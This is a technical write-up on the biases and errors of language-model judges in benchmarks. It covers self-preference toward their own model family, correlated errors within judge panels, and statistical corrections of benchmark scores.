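The judges rarely mentioned the labels that influenced them most. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the ethnicity label barely affected its choices. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no justification mentioned them. Reading a judge's justifications is therefore a poor way to find out what influenced its verdicts, and swapping the labels and grading again is much more informative.

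Some shifts are reasonable, because an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. A strong preference for stories by educated authors is harder to defend.

For a dialogue benchmark, the safest approach is to remove the assistant's name and any dates from the conversation before the judge reads it. The user's description sometimes has to stay because some items depend on it.

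### What has changed in 2026 judges

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five from 2026. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts but at most 6% of the newer ones', not counting the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. Some recent models are more sensitive to answer order. The MiniMax models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts.

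None of the five newer judges had a clear bias towards an answer said to come from a famous model or to be preferred by most people. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim that 90% of people prefer the other answer, then explains that popularity doesn't measure accuracy. One example can't show how often judges do this, but the older judges lacked this kind of openness.

Emotional tone and invented citations affect the newer judges as much as the older ones. On pairs of answers to factual questions, the five newer judges' accuracy fell from 94% to 98% down to 77% to 84% after the researchers added padding or an emotional tone. Part of this drop may be justified. Both answers in these pairs are correct and differ mainly in clarity, so an angry or fearful rewrite may make the better one worse. Some of the invented citations are also implausible enough to deserve distrust.

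The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They would suit yes/no checklists, and they cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 language models. But the order of the answers biased all eight, and claims about what most people prefer biased five. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

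The models' probabilities help identify unstable verdicts. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A tester could therefore pass uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but this would miss some errors, because an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer changed even confident verdicts.

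## Judges that favour their own or related models

A company that tests its own assistant often has a judge from the same model family available. If that judge wrongly passes more items for models in its family than for other models, the company's assistant will score too high relative to its competitors.

### Measuring self-preference

A judge that gives its own answers high marks is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. It may also be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues allow for both possibilities by looking only at items that an answer really failed:

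self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

Models from the judge's own family get a separate ratio instead of being counted as unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that passes everything also has a ratio of 1, so the ratio doesn't measure how good a judge is.

A large ratio can come from two small rates. Suppose judge A wrongly passes 4% of the items it failed as an assistant and 1% of those other models failed, while judge B wrongly passes 60% and 50%. Judge A's ratio is 4 and judge B's is 1.2. But if every assistant fails 40 items in 100, judge A raises its own score by 1.2 points relative to other models' scores, and judge B raises its own by 4.

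The ratio also doesn't count false fails, so it would stay at 1 even if a judge helped its own family by wrongly failing rivals' good answers.

Differences in answer quality can badly distort estimates of bias that compare a judge's marks for its own family with its marks for other families. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open model families, which chose the better of two answers. By this comparison, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge did not favour its family at all. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The paper also compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for those answers. By that measure, the advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

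### Items that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models from five families answer the same prompts and then judge their own and one another's answers. Two of their three datasets have items with a definite answer that a program can check. One, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as not to use commas. The other consists of 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests. For each test, the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass.

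The table shows the LiveCodeBench results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

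GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but had by far the highest ratio. How it graded its own failures had little effect on its overall accuracy because they made up less than 2% of all the failures it graded.

The ratio is a poor guide to how much the scores change. GPT-5 failed only about 6% of the tests, so a judge that passes 38% of those failures instead of 1.9% raises GPT-5's score by about 2 points. Llama 4 Maverick failed about 36% of the tests, so its much smaller ratio adds about 7 points. A tester should report both false-pass rates along with the ratio.

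A strong model's few mistakes are probably subtle, so any judge might miss them. To test whether this explained the effect, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. If difficulty explained the whole effect, the ratio within each group would be about 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the groups where the judges were right 50% to 70% of the time, and 7 where they were right 70% to 80% of the time. Where they were right 80% to 90% of the time, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was only 1.1 in the 50–60% group.

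They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was about 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 against GPT-oss-120B and 12 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the ratio of 20.

Neither check can distinguish favouritism from a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when writing the code, it may misinterpret the problem the same way when judging it. Favouritism and repeated mistakes both make the score too high, but hiding the author's identity would not correct a repeated mistake.

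The evidence from IFEval, which uses simpler instructions, is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. It had failed only 32 items and wrongly passed seven of them. If it had wrongly passed five, the ratio would have been about 1.05.

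Longer reasoning did not reduce the judges' bias towards their own or related models on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with reasoning, but its bias ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's bias ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

### Medical items

Physicians wrote HealthBench's items, which are closer to those on a dialogue checklist but can't be checked by a program. So Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the correct answer. They then calculated how many more points each judge gave each assistant than the panel did, and subtracted the judge's average over all twelve assistants to allow for general leniency.

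GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily change the order of the leading models. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points and the scores of the two larger models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8.

Subtracting the average does not completely remove leniency, because a lenient judge adds the most points to assistants that fail the most items. Gemma 3 4B was one of the weaker assistants, and four judges from other families also overrated it by 3 to 5 points, so some of its bonus is probably not self-preference. But when the researchers compared it only with assistants of similar quality, its ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.35. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 in the same test, which is still a clear bias.

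The two Llama judges showed no self-preference here. Their ratios were 0.71 and 0.80, so they were stricter with their own failures than with other models'. On LiveCodeBench, the same judges had ratios of 1.34 and 1.17, so a judge that doesn't favour its own family on one benchmark may do so on another.

The panel that sets the correct answers consists of language models, which may be biased themselves. Every judge is on the panel or has a related model on it, so some of a judge's favouritism may be built into the correct answers and go uncounted. When Pombal and colleagues left each judge's family out of the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. The Llama judges stayed well below 1.

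That accounts for related models on the panel, but not for mistakes that the whole panel makes. GPT-5, which was not on the panel, had the highest HealthBench score of the twelve assistants, so it may be right when it credits its own answer with a medical point that most of the panel missed. The panel's members agree only moderately with physicians, so the 4.6-point bonus measures disagreement with other models rather than errors as judged by physicians. The LiveCodeBench results don't have this weakness.

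To find which items are most prone to self-preference, the researchers estimated how much more likely a judge was to overrate an answer it had written itself. The table compares this effect across kinds of item. A figure of 2 means that having written the answer multiplied the judge's odds of overrating it by twice as much as it did for ordinary items.

| Kind of item | Relative effect on the odds | 95% interval |
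|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Seeking context | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Negative items | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Negative items describe something an answer should not do, so a judge that overlooks the fault overrates the answer. These items are compared with positive items, and the other rows are compared with items that have no theme label. Seeking context is the theme closest to hidden requirements, and its interval includes 1, so there is no clear sign that it is worse than average. The estimate for communication is too uncertain to rely on, and the researchers warn that their intervals tend to be slightly too narrow.

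### Why a judge might favour its relatives

Pombal and colleagues suggest a reason why self-preference is stronger in pairwise comparison than on checklists: a judge can more easily identify its own answer when it sees a rival's answer next to it. (They compared the two methods on IFEval, using only the nine open models because of cost.)

To test whether recognition was the cause, they asked each of the nine open models whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. On IFEval, the ratios were nearly equal, at 1.16 and 1.09. Recognition may not be the cause even on LiveCodeBench, since a judge might be more willing to claim an answer that looks correct. But telling a judge who wrote a text can bias its verdict in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias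 in LLM Judges* (2026).

A judge may also prefer text that resembles what it would have written. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave the words of a related model about twice the probability it gave those of an unrelated one. When the researchers controlled for this, the preference for related models shrank by 61%. They caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the bias. A separate check with human ratings left the preference unchanged, so it doesn't seem to arise because related models give better answers.

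Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity as the explanation. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio should have been about 1. The two studies used different models and different kinds of grading, so both results may be right.

**Related training data.** Developers often train one model on text written by another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged pairs of the trained copies.

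The bias score compares how often a student model's teacher and another judge choose that student. If the teacher chooses it 60% of the time and the other judge 40%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's rate is 20% above that. The score is the mean of this percentage for both students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the score was 23.6% for the smaller student model. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero.

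They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author was trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When asked to recognize their students, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but a small program trained for the task could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a related model without being able to identify it. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

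These judges compared pairs, so the effect on checklist verdicts may be smaller. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias when judges scored single texts. Twelve models wrote and scored captions for 4,500 images. After the researchers adjusted for caption quality and judge strictness, all twelve favoured their own captions. Some also favoured captions by related models, perhaps because the models share components and training data.

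### One family in several roles

This bias can enter a hidden-requirement benchmark in more places, because language models may write the checklist, play the user, answer the user and judge. The clearest sign of a problem in dialogue comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues' *EIBench* (2026), which tests emotional support and conflict rather than hidden requirements. The model that plays the user also scores the conversation by recording how the user's mood and trust change. The researchers ran the benchmark once with Qwen3-Max in this role and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

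| Assistant | Scored by Qwen3-Max | Scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank among 15 in a human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) | 8th |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) | 9th |

A double difference removes both the assistants' overall quality and the scorers' overall leniency:

(20.6 − 14.8) − (14.4 − 23.3) = 14.7

Together, the two models therefore gained 14.7 points from scoring themselves, on a scale from −100 to 100. This calculation can't show how much each model gained, or whether a model scored its own replies generously or was easier for its own family to please when it played the user. The two scorers largely agreed on the other models, with a correlation of 0.93 between their rankings.

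Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, come closest to testing self-preference on hidden requirements. Their benchmark includes 38 professional consultations in which the user starts with an incomplete request and reveals more only when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays both the user and the judge. To check for self-preference, the researchers gave both roles to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then to GPT-5.4, and retested three assistants. The table shows how many of the 38 tasks each assistant passed on all three attempts, converted from the paper's percentages.

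| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

Claude ranked first under every judge, so its first place didn't depend on a Claude judge. But it led by only one or two tasks, and the test is too small to rule out a moderate bias. When GPT replaced Claude as the judge, GPT's result fell by five tasks, compared with seven for Claude and twelve for Gemini, which could indicate self-preference. When Gemini was the judge, its result fell by three tasks and the others' by two each, which is evidence against self-preference.

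Ye and colleagues changed the simulated user and the judge together because a saved conversation fixes what the user says, so regrading it would miss any bias in the simulated user. Their method is good for measuring the combined effect. Saved conversations are better for measuring the judge's bias alone, because every judge reads the same words.

InfoQuest separates the roles more, but not completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user, and four of the twelve assistants that de Oliveira and colleagues tested are Gemini models. To reduce bias, they chose a third model, Selene 1 Mini, as the judge. But according to *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), Selene's developers made it by further training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the twelve assistants. That assistant came last, but favouritism could still have raised its score.

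### What nobody has tested

No published study seems to have measured self-preference on hidden-requirement items using verdicts that people have checked. The effects of using models from the same family in other pairs of roles are also unknown. The table lists some effects that seem plausible.

| Roles in the same family | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Assistant and judge | The judge passes the kind of vague advice that it would have given itself |
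| Assistant and simulated user | The user answers a loosely worded question that another model would have deflected |
| Assistant and checklist writer | The checklist contains the constraints that the assistant would guess anyway |
| Checklist writer and judge | The judge understands vague items as the writer meant them, which could make it more accurate |

The first effect is the easiest to test. The tester instructs assistants from several model families never to ask about money, checks that they didn't, and gives the conversations to judges from the same families. Every pass on the item "Did the assistant ask about the user's budget?" is a false pass. The tester can calculate the self-preference ratio from these false passes without anyone grading the rest of the checklist.

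To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 10% and 5% at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 430 conversations with seeded failures by models from the judge's own family and 430 by unrelated models. Seeded failures may be easier to spot than real ones, which could hide some of the bias.

To test the other roles, the tester has to run new conversations and change one role at a time. Four families and four roles give 256 combinations, but the tester could start with a different family in each role and then switch each role in turn to the assistant's family.

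### Keeping the families apart

The safest choice is a judge from a model family that has no assistant in the comparison. This is difficult when a benchmark tests every major developer's models. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, requires the simulated user, the judge and the assistant to come from different families. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro serves as both the simulated user and the main judge, and the 17 assistants include Gemini models. The researchers check the results with a DeepSeek judge, but the assistants include DeepSeek models too.

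A tester can still use two judges from different families by leaving out each judge's verdicts on models from its own family. The DeepSeek judge would then score a Gemini assistant, and the Gemini judge would score a DeepSeek assistant. One judge may be stricter than the other, so the tester has to compare them on assistants from other families before ranking their scores together. A panel of judges is another option, but in Pombal and colleagues' tests it reduced self-preference without removing it.

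A related judge is less of a problem when a developer only compares versions of its own assistant, because the judge may favour all of them about equally. It could still favour the version whose style is most like its own. The name of a specialized judge such as Selene may not reveal which model it was built on, so the tester should check.

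## Panels of judges and the errors they share

A tester can give the same conversation to several judges and take the majority verdict. A panel dilutes any one member's self-preference and should also make fewer mistakes than a single judge. The size of this improvement depends on how often the panel's members are wrong about the same items.

### Why a majority should be right more often

The case for panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority errs less often than a single voter, and its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows. For example, if each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

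For a majority vote to improve accuracy on a checklist, each judge has to be right more than half the time on unmet items as well as met ones, and high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback recognized less than 25% of the invalid comments. If nine judges each recognized 25% of unmet items and erred independently, their majority would catch only 5%. A majority vote of such judges is more lenient than a single judge, which is why Jain and colleagues let a minority of judges veto a comment.

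The second premise is harder to check, because when two judges give the same verdict, only someone who knows the correct answer can tell whether they are both wrong.

### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure shared mistakes, a researcher marks each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation between two judges is the phi coefficient of these marks. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

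Suppose *n* judges each have an error rate of *e*, and every pair has an error correlation of *ρ*. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of the panel's average error:

e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e) / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

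Nine judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.7 count as 9 / 6.6, or about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more judges never raises this number above 1/*ρ*.

| Error correlation | Three judges | Nine judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Repeated votes by one model are the least independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the researchers formed juries by sampling the same judge several times. On LLMBar, the error correlation between samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

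In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

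If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The panel still did better than the average judge, which scored about 67.5% on the first dataset. A panel therefore helps a tester who has no human labels and can't tell which judge is best.

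Choosing judges from different companies did not stop them from sharing errors. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between unrelated models, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that errors were clearly more correlated between models that shared a developer or base model, but also that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

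*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found this pattern in newer judges. The table shows four panels that judged which answer was better in the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
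| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of three judges from different companies was the most accurate here, although it had only 1.4 effective votes. Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces random variation, and a panel of weak judges can have many effective votes and still often be wrong. On a second dataset, about safety, the full panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the panel of three.

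Shared errors also make differences between assistants look more certain than they are, because ten judges' verdicts on one checklist item provide less evidence than ten independent verdicts would. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of answers, once counting every vote as a separate observation and once counting each pair of answers as one. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when every vote was counted separately.

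### Agreement with one another and with people

These studies used classification and pairwise comparison. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on written criteria, with 5,003 judgements from seven human-labelled benchmarks. The material included dialogues, essays, chemistry answers and medical replies.

One study compared three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models write no text, so they might make different mistakes from language models.

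Seven of the nine sets of items mostly used graded levels, such as "dull" to "interesting", instead of yes or no. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table shows five of these sets, with Jev and the three language models as judges. The figures are weighted kappas, which count close but different ratings as partial agreement.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with the human label | A human rater with the other raters |
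|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns in dialogues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The human raters often disagreed about the dialogues, so inconsistent labels may explain much of the gap. The judges matched the labels about as well as a human rater matched the other raters.

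On the essays, however, people agreed with each other far more than the judges agreed with them. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, improving the criteria would help more than adding another judge.

They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked the three language models' verdicts on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

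Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because the human raters disagreed on most of the items. That explanation does not work for HealthBench, where the items are yes/no and physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 that Jev got wrong most confidently. The language models repeated Jev's verdicts on those 12 items in 32 of 36 cases, compared with an expected 10.

### Whether RuVerBench contradicts this

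Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research reports and 20.6% for coding sessions. They conclude that mistakes depend more on the individual judge than on how hard an item is.

It does not define the overlap, but the usual measure divides the errors two judges share by all the errors that either makes. The result is lower than the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats. If two judges make 100 errors each and share 28, each repeats 28% of the other's errors, but the overlap is 28 out of 172, or 16%.

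The table shows both studies on the second scale. The RuVerBench rows are estimates that assume this definition and use the judges' average balanced accuracy to calculate the chance level.

| Errors | Repeated by another judge | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research reports | about 28% | about 7% |
| RuVerBench, coding sessions | about 34% | about 13% |
| Jev on HealthBench, all 92 errors | 56% | 28% |
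| Jev on HealthBench, 12 most confident errors | 89% | 28% |

The two findings are compatible because most of the RuVerBench judges' errors are unique to one judge, but the judges still share far more errors than they would by chance. The estimated correlation between their errors is between 0.2 and 0.25, which makes the three judges equivalent to about two independent judges. If the published overlap is instead the share of one judge's errors that another repeats, the correlation is only about 0.1 and the panel is equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges.

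The 96% figure is so much higher partly because it covers only the most confident errors, and an item that completely misleads one judge is likely to mislead others.

Wrong human labels can also inflate the correlation, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly appears to make the same mistake. If two judges each err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong, their measured error correlation would be about 0.33 instead of zero. RuVerBench's double-checked labels may be one reason its judges seem more independent than those on RewardBench.

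But label errors can't be the whole explanation. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that all twelve models' code had failed. A program had run the tests, so any pass from a judge was certainly a mistake. Five judges from different families still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, at 0.15 on a kappa-like scale. For written instructions that every model had failed, agreement was 0.31, though that figure comes from only 60 outputs. If these figures are close to the error correlations, the five judges were worth about three independent votes on the code and two on the instructions.

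### What voting improves

The variance formula separates what a panel can fix from what it can't:

e(1 − e) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the brackets, which comes from errors that each judge makes on its own. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges remove 53% of a single judge's variance, and no number of judges can remove more than 60%.

A panel helps with occasional lapses, such as a judge overlooking a question in the middle of a long paragraph. It also reduces self-preference, because a judge from the assistant's own model family has only one vote. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, a panel of judges from five model families lowered GPT-5's self-preference ratio from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. The other four judges have no obvious reason to favour GPT-5, so the remaining ratio of 4.2 probably reflects mistakes that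 are hard for any judge to spot. On the simpler instructions in IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

Using a panel often improves accuracy very little over the best single judge. On HealthBench, the majority vote of Rao and Callison-Burch's three language models was right about 77% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini alone, and none of their juries was significantly better than its best member. The best of ten three-judge panels in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points but needed three times as many model calls.

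More elaborate voting rules have not helped much either. The established Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without human labels. In Kohli's main test, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority, because it can treat a shared error as evidence of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human labels per dataset to select among several voting rules, and this procedure led to the simple majority on all eight outside datasets.

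Judges can also debate before they vote. In *SLMJury*, no debate was more accurate than its strongest participant. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% after debating, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone.

No voting rule can recover a correct answer that no judge gave. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests how well models judge plausibility, all 11 judge set-ups disagreed with people on the same 5 of 30 items. If every judge wrongly credits the nine generic tips with identifying campus resources, the panel's agreement score will be as high as if every judge were right. Agreement shows that the judges read the item in the same way, but human labels are still needed to establish whether that reading is the intended one.

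### Sending items to a person

A tester can accept the judges' verdicts on most items and have a person grade only those where the verdicts differ or confidence is low.

Suppose two judges each get 100 of 1,000 yes/no verdicts wrong. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong, so a careful person can correct the mistake.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent to a person | 180 | 108 |
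| Wrong verdicts on which both judges agree | 10 | 46 |

When judges share errors, the person has fewer disputes to settle, but more mistakes get through because no judge disputes them.

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Having a person grade every disputed item would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have meant grading 68% of the items by hand. The test dataset contains many deliberately ambiguous items, so a clear checklist should produce fewer disputes.

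A single judge's confidence can also determine which items to send to another grader. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human-labelled examples to set a confidence threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Less certain cases go to a stronger model, and the system abstains if no model is confident enough. On a set of answer pairs where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs. A person could grade the rest. The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so some confident mistakes remain.

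Sending uncertain items to another model does much more to cut costs than to improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model answer first and passed the items it was less confident about to a language model. On most sets, this could match the best language model for less than half the cost. But with an inexpensive second model, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The second model can't correct the first model's confident errors because it never receives those items, and it would have made most of the same errors anyway.

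Human graders who receive only the disputed verdicts won't see those errors either, so the tester should also send them a random sample of the confident, unanimous ones. With a correlation of 0.4 in the example above, about 5% of the agreed verdicts are wrong. Checking 200 would turn up about ten mistakes, but checking 50 could easily turn up only one or none. The tester should mix these items with the disputed ones so that the graders can't tell which the judges disagreed on.

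If most of the disputes are about a few checklist items, the tester should rewrite those items before paying people to settle each case. Pombal and colleagues found that removing items with low agreement between judges reduced self-preference on IFEval, but removing difficult items also changes what the benchmark measures.

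## Correcting benchmark scores for the judge's errors

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct an assistant's score without knowing which verdicts were wrong. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that both people and the judge have graded. The correction can work well for one assistant's score, but it can make a comparison between two assistants worse than if the scores were left uncorrected.

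### Why the raw score is biased

Let θ be the share of checklist items that the assistant truly met, and *p* the share that the judge passes. Passes come from met items that the judge recognizes and unmet items that it lets through, so on average:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. They cancel out at only one true score:

θ = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

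For the invented judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, that score is 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses these rates to show that the raw score is too high for any assistant below 75% and too low for any assistant above it. Assistants that miss most hidden requirements are far below 75%, which is why this judge gave the weaker assistant a score of 42% when it had met only 20% of its items. Running more conversations would make the 42% more precise but would not correct this error.

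### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their formula solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of an assistant's items, the true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%.

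The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A poor judge has a small *J*, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula in a study of human and AI reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw match rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches are false passes, but it barely changes a rate of 20%. The study's main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

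The corrected score is also less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are estimates. With *n* benchmark verdicts, *m₁* met items and *m₀* unmet items in the calibration set, its variance is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

In the 80% example, with 5,000 benchmark verdicts and 100 calibration items of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates would give a margin of about 1.7 points. Both figures assume independent verdicts.

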